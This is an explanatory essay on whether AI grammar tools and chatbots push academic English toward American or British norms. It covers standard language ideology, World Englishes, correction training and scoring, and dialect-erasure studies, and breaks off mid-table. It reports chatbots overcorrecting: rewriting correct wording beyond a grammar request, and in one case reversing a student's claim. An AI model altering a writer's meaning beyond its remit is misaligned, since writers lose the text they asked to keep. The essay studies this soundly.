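# Do AI writing tools push academic English toward one standard?

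## What do "standard English" and "native-speaker norm" mean?

AI writing tools are programs that correct, complete or rephrase what a person has written. They include grammar checkers such as Grammarly, and chatbots such as ChatGPT when a writer asks them to improve the English in a draft. Researchers use both to prepare papers for English-language journals. Many of these researchers write English as an L2, a language learned after their first language (the L1). Others grew up with Indian English, Nigerian English or another variety that differs from American and British English. Linguists disagree about whether the tools push all this writing toward one kind of English. They argue in terms from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, and most of those terms are older than the tools.

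### A convention, and a belief about it

English, like French or Spanish, has a standard variety, which schools teach, dictionaries describe and publishers print. James Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares it to standard weights, measures and electrical plugs. Standardising something means imposing uniformity on it. English speakers use both "you were" and "you was", but the standard admits only "you were", although either form would provide uniformity. Similarly, Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both "soap" and "sope", and English later settled on "soap" but could equally have settled on "sope".

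Milroy calls a standard variety "highly functional" because people understand it over a much wider area than any local dialect, and because legal or commercial documents need wording that everyone reads the same way. Dozens of competing written forms would hurt a society that depends on wide communication as much as dozens of currencies would.

James Milroy argues that most speakers of a standardised language take its conventions for facts about the language itself. To them, "I saw it" is obviously right and "I seen it" is obviously wrong. If pressed, someone may explain that "seen" is a participle and cannot serve as a past tense, but Milroy treats this as a reason found afterwards. If "I seen it" had become the standard form, it would now be correct. The belief that one variety is correct and that departures from it are faults is called standard language ideology. James and Lesley Milroy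 developed the idea in Britain. In the United States, Rosina Lippi-Green defined it as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language" and studied how schools, courts and the media promote it. *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination* (Curzan, Queen and colleagues, 2023) quotes a later definition that also covers writing. In that definition, dominant institutions impose the idealised language and take the written form as their model, though the language is drawn mostly from upper-middle-class speech.

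One way to tell the convention from the belief is to imagine that every school, dictionary and journal switched to "I seen it" on the same morning. Someone who values the standard purely as a convention would complain about having to relearn it but accept the change, while someone who believes the standard is inherently better would think English had got worse.

The belief affects how people are treated. Since anyone can supposedly learn the correct forms, others blame speakers who do not use them, and employers feel no embarrassment about turning them away. Milroy objects that language here stands in for class and ethnicity, on which the same employers could not openly discriminate. Curzan and colleagues give the example of a co-author from the American South who says "we might should go to the beach today". The doubled verb means precisely that we probably ought to go, though it may not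 be feasible. Southern children learn it as toddlers, but many Americans hear it as a sign of poor education.

The linguist Einar Haugen described four stages by which a dialect becomes the standard, which Curzan and colleagues summarise. First, speakers with prestige supply the dialect (selection). Its vocabulary and styles then grow until it can serve for law and science (elaboration). Reference works fix its forms (codification). Finally, schools, government and the media adopt it, and universities and professions require command of it (acceptance). In the United States, a loose network of teachers, editors and usage-guide writers maintains the standard, and Curzan and colleagues add the grammar checkers in word processors to this list. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) argues that chatbots also reinforce the standard by treating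 Standard American English as the default.

It can be very hard to tell from a single correction whether an editor is following the convention or acting on the belief. An editor who changes "might should" to "should perhaps" may only want to avoid confusing a reader in Seoul, or may think the original ignorant, and the edit looks the same either way. Responding to the grammarian Randolph Quirk at a British Council conference in 1984, Crystal agreed with his emphasis on standard English but worried that discussion of standards very quickly stops being about language at all.

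### Whose usage counts

French has an academy that rules on usage, but English does not. Braj Kachru recounts in *Norms, Models, and Identities* that Jonathan Swift tried to get one founded in Britain in 1712 and John Adams tried in America in 1780, but both failed. Authority over English usage therefore rests on the habits of some group of speakers, and someone has to choose which group.

*Standard Language Myth*, a chapter by Lippi-Green, describes how the editors of *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* chose pronunciations in 1993. They relied on "educated speakers", among them politicians, professors, doctors, engineers, preachers and journalists, whom an editor followed on radio and television. In the preface, they concede that no other objective standard exists and that educated speakers vary a good deal among themselves. The method is somewhat circular, since command of the standard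 helps people get those jobs.

The native-speaker norm applies this same choice to the whole world, making the usage of educated native speakers, chiefly American or British, the measure of good English for everybody. The name is a little misleading, because the norm excludes some native usage, such as the "might should" of some Southerners. Nobody grows up speaking the English of journal articles either, and L1 writers also have to learn it, though they start much closer to it. There are also at least two such norms, American and British, and supporters of one have sometimes criticized the other. Kachru reports that in 1995 Prince Charles called American English "very corrupting".

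### World Englishes

Kachru's work challenged the idea that English should be judged against native speakers' usage. He introduced the term "World Englishes" at a conference of English teachers in 1984, according to Purdue OWL's *World Englishes*, and later proposed a model of three concentric circles.

The inner circle consists of countries where English is the main first language, such as the United States, Britain and Australia. The outer circle consists of countries such as India, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore, where colonial rule introduced English and it is still used in national life as an additional language. In the expanding circle, which includes China, Egypt, Iran and South Korea, people learn English mainly as a foreign language. These circles matter here mainly because of where each gets its rules. Kachru classes both the inner and the outer circle as norm-providing. Indian English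 has its own centres of authority, so an educated speaker in Delhi can be correct by Indian standards without following British ones. He classes the expanding circle as norm-dependent because its speakers take their model from elsewhere. He also remarks that people are often confused about this in practice, taking one variety as their norm while speaking another.

An error is a failed attempt to follow a rule, so a usage that is established in a variety of English is not an error. A learner who writes "she have finished" in one paragraph and "she has finished" in the next is trying to follow a rule and sometimes failing. An Indian manager who "prepones" a meeting, or moves it to an earlier time, is using English correctly, because the verb is regular, colleagues understand it, and educated Indians use it. "Outstation", meaning "out of town", is likewise established in several Asian Englishes.

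Some cases in academic prose are harder to classify, such as "many researches". American and British editors today treat "research" as uncountable and remove the plural. But linguists have described plurals of such nouns ("equipments", "furnitures") as a regular pattern in several outer-circle varieties, and Michael Faraday called his collected papers *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. A Nigerian author who writes "many researches" may be following a local pattern, while under Kachru's scheme a Chinese author who writes it has made a mistake, because China has no English norm of its own. A correction program that has only the sentence to work from cannot tell which case applies.

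Some scholars reject the second half of that verdict. They study English as a lingua franca, a common language between people who mostly do not share a first one, and they doubt that a Chinese physicist writing for a Brazilian one is still a "learner". Chen, Harrison and Weekly distinguish learners from users by context. In their view, students who leave the classroom and use English become lingua franca users, whatever their proficiency. They also think errors matter more in academic writing than in spontaneous speech, so their argument does not eliminate the category of error. Heng Hartse (2018), in *On the Possibility of a Non-Error-Based Approach to Second Language Writing*, describes how he and Ryuko Kubota asked whether scholarly publishing could handle L2 writers' texts without the notion of error.

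### Why academic publishing is a special case

Researchers have much less choice of language and audience than most writers. More than 90% of scientific papers appear in English, according to an estimate reported by Nature Middle East. McKinley and Rose (2023), in *Journal editors and reviewers need to evaluate papers on scientific merit*, say that academics who use English as a lingua franca are now the majority, and that China has overtaken the United States in high-quality natural-science papers. So most academics' writing is judged by the usage of a native-speaking minority.

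Journals put the native-speaker norm in writing, though vaguely. Jim McKinley and Heath Rose read the author guidelines of 210 leading journals in 27 disciplines for *Conceptualizations of language errors, standards, norms and nativeness in English* (2018). Most guidelines were inflexible about variant uses of English. Some either required "good English" without explaining what that meant or identified it as American or British, and many described second-language writers as falling short of native standards. In early 2021, Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, gave its editors a stock sentence for papers with weak English: "You may wish to ask a native speaker to check your manuscript". It has since replaced "native speaker" with "fluent English speaker". Dove Medical Press' *Does your manuscript need to have its English improved?* still recommends a native-speaking colleague as an alternative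 to paid editing.

Surveys in biology show the same pattern. *Academic publishing requires linguistically inclusive policies* (Arenas-Castro, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2024) examined the guidelines of 736 journals in late 2021. Two journals promised not to reject a paper solely for its perceived standard of English, and 58% directed authors to commercial editing services. The count of two probably makes journals look harsher than they are, because the researchers counted a policy as absent wherever the guidelines did not mention it. *Language Barriers in Organismal Biology* (Nolde-Lopez, Bundus and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 230 journals and used a separate "ambiguous" category for those that stressed good English without threatening rejection. It also found exceptions, such as *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, whose editors promised not to reject any paper for poor language.

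Journals are also less strict in practice than in policy. McKinley and Rose report "many researches" in more than 56,000 Elsevier papers and "despite of" in about 278,000. They give no denominators and do not separate L1 from L2 authors, so the counts cannot show how common the forms are or which group uses them more. The counts do show that such phrases regularly get past reviewers and copyeditors.

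A journal can be lenient about authors' English without publishing more varied English, however. At one UCL Press journal, the *Author guidelines* steer authors who need help toward "a native English language colleague". At another, the *Author guidelines* commit the editorial board to judging a paper on its merit and disregarding its grammar, expressly to encourage authors who are not native speakers. That journal then copyedits every paper it accepts and publishes in British English.

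The biology surveys describe guidelines from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Academic writers were already under pressure to follow American and British usage, and firms were already selling editing to help them do it. To show that AI tools have moved academic English toward a native-speaker norm, a study has to find a shift beyond what editors and editing firms were already producing.

### More than grammar, and more than one claim

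Varieties of English differ in how writers build a text as well as in words and grammar. A rhetorical tradition is a set of habits for arranging and supporting an argument, shared by writers schooled in the same language or culture, such as where to put the main point or how openly to contradict a senior colleague. Contrastive rhetoric, the field that grew from Robert Kaplan's work in the 1960s, compares these habits across languages. Kachru includes distinct ways of organising discourse among the features of the newer Englishes, so a tool could in principle keep a writer's Indian spelling while changing the argument to follow American habits.

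Critics of AI tools often describe several effects together. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues (2026) write of AI's potential to "homogenise linguistic styles, privilege dominant English varieties, and marginalise scholarly voices". These are three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Homogenisation means that texts by different writers become more alike. Convergence means that they move toward a stated benchmark, such as papers by US authors. Either can happen without the other. Suppose the typical US paper scores 10 on some scale, and papers by two L2 writers score 2 and 6. If a tool moves both to 4, the papers become identical on this scale, but their average distance from the US score is still 6. If it moves them to 5 and 9, that average falls to 3, but the papers are as far apart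 as before. A tool could also draw everyone toward a style that no group of human writers had before, making academic English both more uniform and less native.

Measuring how far a text has moved toward a standard does not show whether anyone was harmed. To show harm, one has to say who is worse off, and compared with what. An edit that removes every trace of Indian English from a paper may get its author published, while any harm may fall on other Indian writers, whose own usage then looks a little more like a mistake. Harm can also occur when no text has changed, as when a reviewer marks down "many researches" in a paper whose author never used a writing tool.

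## Why would a grammar corrector favour one English over others?

Modern grammar correctors learn from examples, and the people who prepared those examples had to decide what counts as an error. So a corrector may change "many researches" every time it appears, even though no programmer wrote a rule favouring American or British English.

### Learning from annotators' corrections

Computer scientists call the task grammatical error correction (GEC), which means turning a text with errors into one without them. To train a program to do this, they collect writing by English learners, have annotators correct it, and give the program pairs of original and corrected sentences. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, illustrate this with the pair "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat". Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger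 Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, used a standard collection with 34,308 training sentences. It draws on Write & Improve, a Cambridge website where learners submit essays for feedback.

Some correctors label every word with an action, such as "keep", "delete" or "replace". Others work like translation software, turning faulty English into correct English. Both learn what counts as an error from annotators' corrections rather than from a grammar book. If an annotator changes "many researches" to "much research" in a Nigerian student's essay, the program learns to make that change for everyone, because the training examples normally don't record the writer's variety of English.

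Nguyen, Taslimipoor and Yuan (2025), in *What can NLP do for linguistics?*, reasoned that a program trained to find departures from standard English could help linguists document varieties that nobody has described yet. They took programs trained mainly on Cambridge learner texts and ran them on 485 sentences that people in Singapore had submitted to Write & Improve. The sentences contained seven known features of Singaporean English, including the omission of "be", as in "laksa very hot". The most detailed error detector and the human annotators both flagged all seven.

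The researchers also tested the same detector on conversations among Vietnamese immigrants in Canberra, where it flagged all 62 omissions of "be" and 260 of 280 verbs without past-tense marking. A corrector trained on similar texts repaired 53 of the 62 omissions but none of the 280 verbs. A corrector can therefore leave much non-standard English unchanged, though because of cautious training rather than any knowledge of the variety. The Singapore sample was also small, with only 36 sentences that contained anything relevant, and some of those may have contained ordinary learners' mistakes.

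### Minimal edits, fluency edits and overcorrection

Annotators also need to know how much to change. A minimal edit corrects only clear errors and keeps the writer's wording. A fluency edit also changes grammatical wording to make it sound more natural or native. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a learner's sentence about wanting to "explain" an experience, with the "to" missing before the verb. The minimal edit mainly adds "to". The fluency edit also replaces "explain" with "tell you about", because English speakers more often use that phrase when talking about an experience. The survey notes that the two kinds of edit are very hard to separate.

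*JFLEG* (2017), the main test set for fluency correction, told annotators that a sentence needs no edits if it is already grammatical and "sounds natural". The native English speakers among its creators examined 100 pairs of original and corrected sentences and found a minimal edit in 69% of the corrections and a fluency edit in 25%.

Whether a sentence sounds natural depends on the reader. Karpo and Chernodub describe the aim of fluency correction as "native-sounding text", and Staruch and colleagues describe it as native-language fluency, so the native-speaker norm is part of how researchers define the task. A fluency editor who removes "prepone" from a correct sentence of Indian English is doing the job as described. Minimal editing gives the writer more protection, but only if the annotator recognises the usage, because an annotator who thinks "prepone" is a mistake will remove it under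 either instruction.

A grammar corrector overcorrects when it changes text that contained no error, although the user asked only for correction. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024) warns in its ethics statement that chatbots may treat dialect forms as errors. It describes the older, specialised correctors as safer, partly because they are better at making minimal edits.

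### Producing likely text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on general language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When a user asks for a correction, the model writes the whole passage out again, choosing each piece according to how likely it is after the instruction, the original text and the words already written. The original strongly influences those likelihoods, so most of its wording usually survives, but the model can still change a correct phrase. If "prepone" is rare in the training text and "move forward" is common, the model's training favours "move forward", although both are correct for an Indian writer.

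Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to this training goal and to the later training that makes models flexible at following instructions. They accidentally observed something similar when they asked a version of Meta's Llama model only to remove stray spaces from sentences that annotators had already corrected. The model also changed the wording of 6% to 8% of the sentences. In the samples they checked, 72% to 81% of these changes were necessary because the annotators had missed real errors, so the human corrections were a less reliable standard than they seemed.

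Newer models still overcorrect. Karpo and Chernodub gave seven models a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 58% of the changes matched the annotators', and for several other models the share was below 45%. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because a mismatch can also be a good correction that the annotators had not thought of. The earlier *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (2023) found that the systems that strayed furthest from minimal edits produced the most fluent sentences. On short sentences, Grammarly kept to minimal edits less closely than two leading research systems, and ChatGPT did not keep to them very closely either.

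If the argument from likelihood is right, models should assign a higher probability to standard English even when the writer is using another variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this on six openly available models. African American English has a consistent grammar of its own and more than 30 million speakers. The researchers split real tweets in two and gave each model the first part with two possible endings. For example, "But I ain't doing no dishes" could be followed by "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". On average, all six models assigned a higher probability to the standard endings, even after an African American English opening. The preference for the standard version was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

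The size of that gap is hard to interpret because people wrote the tweets, while Google's Gemini model wrote the standard versions. Language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text, whatever its dialect. When the researchers asked the models directly which ending fitted better after an African American English opening, most still chose the standard English ending, but Google's Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time. Evidently, a model can pick the ending that suits the writer when asked and still be less likely to produce it.

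### Training on people's preferences

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it further on human judgements. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes how annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score new answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the chatbot on the choices directly.

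Suppose a user asks for a grammar check and both candidate answers fix the same three errors, but one also smooths the rest of the paragraph. An annotator may well choose the smoother one, and cannot ask the author whether the original wording was deliberate. A chatbot trained on many such choices would learn to polish when the user asked only for correction. Researchers suspect a similar process is why models use words such as "delve" so often.

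Polished English need not be American English, and the evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* reports biases against African American English in reward models. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward models' scores for matched texts in standard American and African American English, and found a less consistent pattern. If the scores depended only on meaning, the differences should average zero. For eight of the ten models they did not, but every model scored one dialect higher on some topics and the other higher on others. In one family of models, instruction tuning reversed the average difference, from +0.41 to −0.19. Preference training may explain why chatbots polish so much, but these results make it a poor explanation for a steady pull toward standard American English.

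### What the usual score rewards

Developers choose between correctors by comparing each program's edits with an answer key, which is the set of edits that annotators made to the same text. Precision (P) is the share of the program's edits that are in the key. Recall (R) is the share of the key's edits that the program made. The usual score combines them:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. A program with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with precision of 0.5 and recall of 0.9 scores only 0.55. Staruch and colleagues explain that benchmarks built on learners' texts count a wrong correction as worse than a missed error. This should help speakers of World Englishes because needless changes lower the score, but whether a change counts as needless depends on the answer key.

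Suppose annotators mark ten edits in a draft by an Indian author. Seven correct misspellings and other plain errors, and three remove established features of Indian English. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (Demszky, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) lists 22 such features, mostly from conversation, with examples like "I was there yesterday only", "he is having a television" and "every year inflation is there". One program makes all ten edits, and another makes only the seven corrections. The table shows how both score against the ten edits, and how they would score if the annotators had known Indian English and marked only the seven errors.

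| Program | Key with all 10 edits | Key with only the 7 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all 10 edits | P = 1, R = 1, F0.5 = 1.00 | P = 0.7, R = 1, F0.5 = 0.74 |
| Leaves the 3 Indian features alone | P = 1, R = 0.7, F0.5 = 0.92 | P = 1, R = 1, F0.5 = 1.00 |

With the first key, the program that respects the author's variety loses 0.08 and comes second. With the other key, the ranking reverses, and the program that standardises everything loses 0.26 because the formula favours precision. The formula could therefore penalise changes to Indian English quite heavily if the annotators accepted Indian English as correct.

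A loss of 0.08, or 8 points on researchers' usual 100-point scale, is very large in this field. Karpo and Chernodub report 78.32 for their best instructions to a chatbot and 78.70 for the best specially trained single model, a difference of 0.38. Real drafts would usually contain a smaller share of local features than the invented one, but an otherwise perfect program that did not make two of every hundred marked edits would still lose about 0.4 points. Scores also shape the tools. When Karpo and Chernodub refined their instructions with an AI agent, they kept a change only if it raised F0.5 on their development texts.

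A similar problem has turned up with singular "they", another legitimate usage. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) added examples of it to a set of test sentences and ran three correctors on both versions. The correctors' F0.5 scores were 6.2 to 9.5 points lower on the version with singular "they". The study could detect this fault because its answer key accepted the usage. If the key had treated singular "they" as an error, the same behaviour would have raised the scores.

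Researchers have other complaints about answer keys, but fixing those problems would not necessarily help World Englishes. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) objects that keys undervalue systems that paraphrase well, because annotators are often told to stay close to the original. It suggests studying how people edit a system's output instead, but the results would still depend on whose English those people speak. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) ranks edits by how much a sentence's fluency score worsens without them. It mentions perplexity as one such score, which measures how improbable a text is for a language model. If models assign higher probability to standard English, removing a local feature could rank as an important correction.

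### "Avail of" in Dublin

In the discussion published by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, Iker Erdocia, a sociolinguist at Dublin City University, says that both AI writing assistants and human reviewers flag his use of "avail of something", which is ordinary Irish English. They suggest "avail oneself of something", the reflexive form found in the dominant varieties. He finds this strange, since he works in Ireland.

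Each stage of training could produce that correction. To an annotator who does not know the Irish usage, "avail of" looks like a verb with a missing pronoun, which is an easy mistake for a learner to make. The reflexive form is probably more common in the edited prose used to train a general language model. Erdocia's first language is Spanish, and he says that some oddities in his English do come from it, so a program that took his first language into account would have even more reason to treat "avail of" as a learner's error. To judge the phrase correctly, the program would need information about where he lives and which English he has chosen to write.

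Erdocia offers this as an anecdote and does not name the tools. The human reviewers also objected, so the tools were applying a norm he would have met anyway. They may still apply it earlier and more often, to drafts that no reviewer has seen.

Some tools let the writer choose a variety. Esther Airemionkhale, another participant in the discussion, notes that Grammarly offers Indian English, though she does not know how full the support is. Christian Mair, a linguist at the University of Freiburg, has asked chatbots for British English and found that they could not sustain even the spelling for more than a few paragraphs. He concludes that in chatbots' formal output only one dominant English remains, the American standard.

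### Tests on varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence for such a default in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They asked GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, to reply to about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English, drawn from informal letters, text messages and social media posts. They picked ten distinctive features for each variety and counted how often these occurred in the messages and in the replies.

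| Variety | Share retained | Features in replies, against those in messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 against 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 against 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 against 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 against 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 against 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 against 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 against 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 against 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 against 40 |
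| Jamaican | 2% | 1 against 51 |

(The half feature arises because two reviewers counted separately and Fleisig and colleagues averaged their counts.)

Nine of the ten British features survived, but this is weak evidence that the replies preserved British English, because eight of the nine are grammatical patterns that almost any reply in standard American English would also contain. Spelling distinguishes the two standards better. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies. For Indian English, it fell from 59% to 9%. Among the eight other varieties, those from more populous countries or communities kept more of their features. This fits the idea that the amount of training text matters, though the researchers had data only on population.

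Native speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales. They rated replies to the other eight varieties as 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message than replies to standard American and British messages. They also rated these replies about 10% more respectful, which the researchers had not expected. Asking the model to imitate the writer's style did not solve the problem. Raters found GPT-4's imitations better at understanding the message than GPT-3.5's, but 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

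All of this evidence comes from replies, and answering a writer in a different variety of English does not correct the writer's text. The low retention figures therefore show which English GPT-3.5 wrote by default, but not whether it would have removed the same features when correcting a draft.

At least two newer studies have tested correction. *A Corpus-Based Morphosyntactic Analysis of Grammarly-Corrected Philippine English Tweets* (2026) ran Grammarly on 160 tweets from eight cities in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. Grammarly often inserted or deleted prepositions, added articles and standardised spelling. The study classified many of its flags as false positives, meaning they marked regular features of Philippine English as errors. But tweets are often written hastily and in shorthand, and some of the corrections would be just as reasonable for an American tweet.

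Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, gave five small open models emails, news articles and social media posts containing 624 instances of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian usage. When told to make each text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 53% of these instances. They removed politeness formulas most often (72%), for example changing "Kindly do X" to "Please do X", and distinctive vocabulary less often (37%). The paper also reports an overall erasure rate of 10%, but this average seems to include the many texts that contained no such usage.

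On average per text, Mistral-7B erased almost six times as much as Qwen3-8B, but Qwen's versions were also the least similar to the originals in meaning, so its low rate may not reflect careful editing. The instruction also matters, because a model asked to make a text sound "more professional" may replace "kindly" even where it has found no error. When the researchers asked only for better clarity and grammar, the average erasure rate fell by about a fifth.

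## What does a model change when it is asked to correct grammar?

When a chatbot overcorrects a draft, it can remove more than the errors. Comparing its version with one in which a person corrected only the errors is one way to find out what else it removed.

### How much of the first language survives

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using native language identification (NLI), which means predicting a writer's first language from a text. The study used 450 essays, averaging 193 words, from Write & Improve, the Cambridge website for learners. Fifty came from speakers of each of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish.

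The researchers hid place names, nationalities, personal names and non-English words in the essays, because details such as Diwali or Delhi could make a writer's first language too easy to guess. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick each writer's first language from a list of the nine, plus "other". Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

GPT-4o judged five versions of every essay: the original, one with minimal edits by a human, one from the automatic minimal-edit corrector that Staruch and colleagues built, and two from GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini produced one version in response to "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors" and the other in response to an instruction to rewrite the text so that it sounded natural and fluent. The last column of the table shows the number of word changes between each version and the human correction.

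| Version | First language identified | Word changes per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 13 |
| Human minimal edits | 85.1% | 0 |
| Automatic minimal edits | 84.2% | 10 |
| Chatbot, asked to correct grammar | 64.9% | 26 |
| Chatbot, asked to paraphrase | 28.7% | 54 |

The human annotators' corrections did little to hide a writer's first language. GPT-4o identified the language in 400 of the original texts, 383 of the human-corrected versions and 292 of the versions the chatbot had corrected for grammar. If the chatbot repaired roughly the same errors as the annotators, about five-sixths of the drop from 400 to 292 came from changes the annotators had thought unnecessary.

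That fraction depends on which model is identifying the writer's first language. When Uluslu and colleagues repeated the test with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, accuracy fell from 75.6% on the original texts to 65.6% after human correction and 44.0% after correction by the chatbot. Qwen evidently got more of its clues from errors, and correcting them accounts for about a third of the loss. The unnecessary changes still did more to hide the writer's first language than the necessary ones.

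The wording of the instruction may explain some of this. "Improve my English grammar" is a looser request than "correct my errors" and could reasonably include polishing. It is also how many people would phrase the request.

The fall in accuracy is evidence of homogenisation, since essays by speakers of different languages became harder to tell apart. The experiment included no native writing for comparison, so it cannot show whether the essays converged on American or British usage. After grammar correction, GPT-4o mostly mistook one first language for another rather than answering "other". After paraphrase, it chose "other" more often, but it also labelled many essays Spanish regardless of the writer's first language. Qwen similarly labelled many essays Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each model associates generic learner English with whichever group of learners is most common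 in its training text.

GPT-4o's habit of answering "Spanish" when in doubt distorts the results for single languages. It still identified 48% of the Spanish speakers after paraphrase, but the habit alone would make it right about them fairly often. The 46% it identified among Hindi speakers is more likely to reflect something in the essays that survived the paraphrase.

### One essay by a Hindi speaker

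In one of these essays, a Hindi speaker wrote that every English learner "searches the way how to learn english" and that nowadays "most of learners searches online method". The human annotator added the missing prepositions and article and corrected the verb, so that learners "search for an online method". The automatic corrector produced the same sentence. The corrected sentence is grammatical, but few native speakers would say that a learner "searches for the way to learn English". Uluslu and colleagues think the phrasing may come from Hindi correlatives, which pair a relative clause with a matching word in the main clause.

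GPT-4o mini went further when asked to correct the grammar. In its version, the learner "searches for ways to learn English", and most learners "look for online methods". It made "the way" plural, changed the second "search" to "look", and replaced "while", which marked a contrast, with "and". The human correction shows that none of these changes was needed to make the sentence grammatical. In the paraphrase, the learner "seeks ways to improve their skills", which is more idiomatic but vaguer, because it leaves out what the learner wanted to learn.

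The same writer opened at least two sentences with "As we know", which presents what follows as knowledge shared with the reader. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that the repetition may reflect how some South Asian schools teach essays, and note that it fits descriptions of Indian English. The phrase is grammatical, and both the automatic corrector and the chatbot's grammar correction left the two openings in place. The paraphrase kept one but cut the other, changing "As we know, to learn any language" to "To learn any language". GPT-4o had picked Hindi for each earlier version of the essay, but picked Chinese, with low confidence, for the paraphrase.

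In this essay, the grammar correction changed phrases but not the way the writer addressed the reader. "As we know" may not be what gave the writer away, because the paraphrase also changed many other things.

Leaving a writer's wording alone has a drawback too. Another sentence in the essay described English as "known as across word where it is not as first the language". The writer probably meant that people know English across the world, even where it is not the first language. The automatic corrector fixed the end of the sentence and left the rest unintelligible. The chatbot turned it into a definition, in which English is "referred to as a foreign language when it is not the first language". This is fluent but probably not what the writer meant, and a human editor could have asked the writer to clarify.

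### Does correcting grammar change the meaning?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots change the meaning of a text even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. The researchers used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their first drafts themselves after experts commented on them, so the researchers could compare a chatbot's changes to each draft with the student's own.

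They asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to work from the first drafts in five ways: revise the essay generally, revise its grammar, revise it "minimally", complete it from its first paragraph, and expand it. To measure changes in meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. The list works like a position on a map, and texts with similar content get nearby positions. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The chatbots' general revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the map where no student's essay had been.

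The results for the "minimal" instruction have little bearing on minimal editing. The paper describes the instruction as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the models were told, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." They used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the students had, and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Claude replaced more of the vocabulary than it did in a general revision. On an index where 0 means identical word frequencies, its "minimal" versions averaged 0.57 and its general revisions 0.48, while the students' own revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. Because the models were asked to rewrite the essays, these changes don't count as overcorrection.

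The instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" is a fairer test. In the main analysis, though, the models also received the experts' comments, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. An instruction to revise for grammar would conflict with a comment that, for example, the second argument needs support.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested the grammar instruction without the comments and report the results in an appendix. Claude moved the essays by 0.010, Gemini by 0.012 and GPT-5 mini by 0.013. With the comments, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, so most of the movement depended on the comments. Measured with a second embedding model, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.04 to 0.05 when asked to revise for grammar, and by 0.24 to 0.35 when asked to rewrite at a similar length. On average, a plain request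 for grammar changed the content very little.

However, an average can hide a serious change in a single essay. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In its grammar revision, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. This reversed the student's premise, so the argument no longer made sense. Claude also dropped the "perhaps" and added a point about production costs, which suggests that it was acting on an expert's comment.

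Embeddings are poor at detecting when a correction reverses a claim. The original and corrected versions share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be similar even though one version contradicts the other. A researcher who had a chatbot correct an abstract would care much more about one reversed comparison than about how far the embeddings moved on average.

### Similar meaning, less variety

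*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. In this study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, chatbots preserved the meaning of texts but made their style more uniform.

The researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers and 1,000 short stories from Reddit, all from before ChatGPT. They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures that include the share of different words, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores, or how widely they spread around their average. The variance is higher when some authors write elaborately and others plainly than when everyone writes at a middling level.

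By their summary, rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%. The largest fall came when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories. The results for the scientific abstracts are less dramatic:

| Model | Variance before | After a grammar instruction | After "rephrase" |
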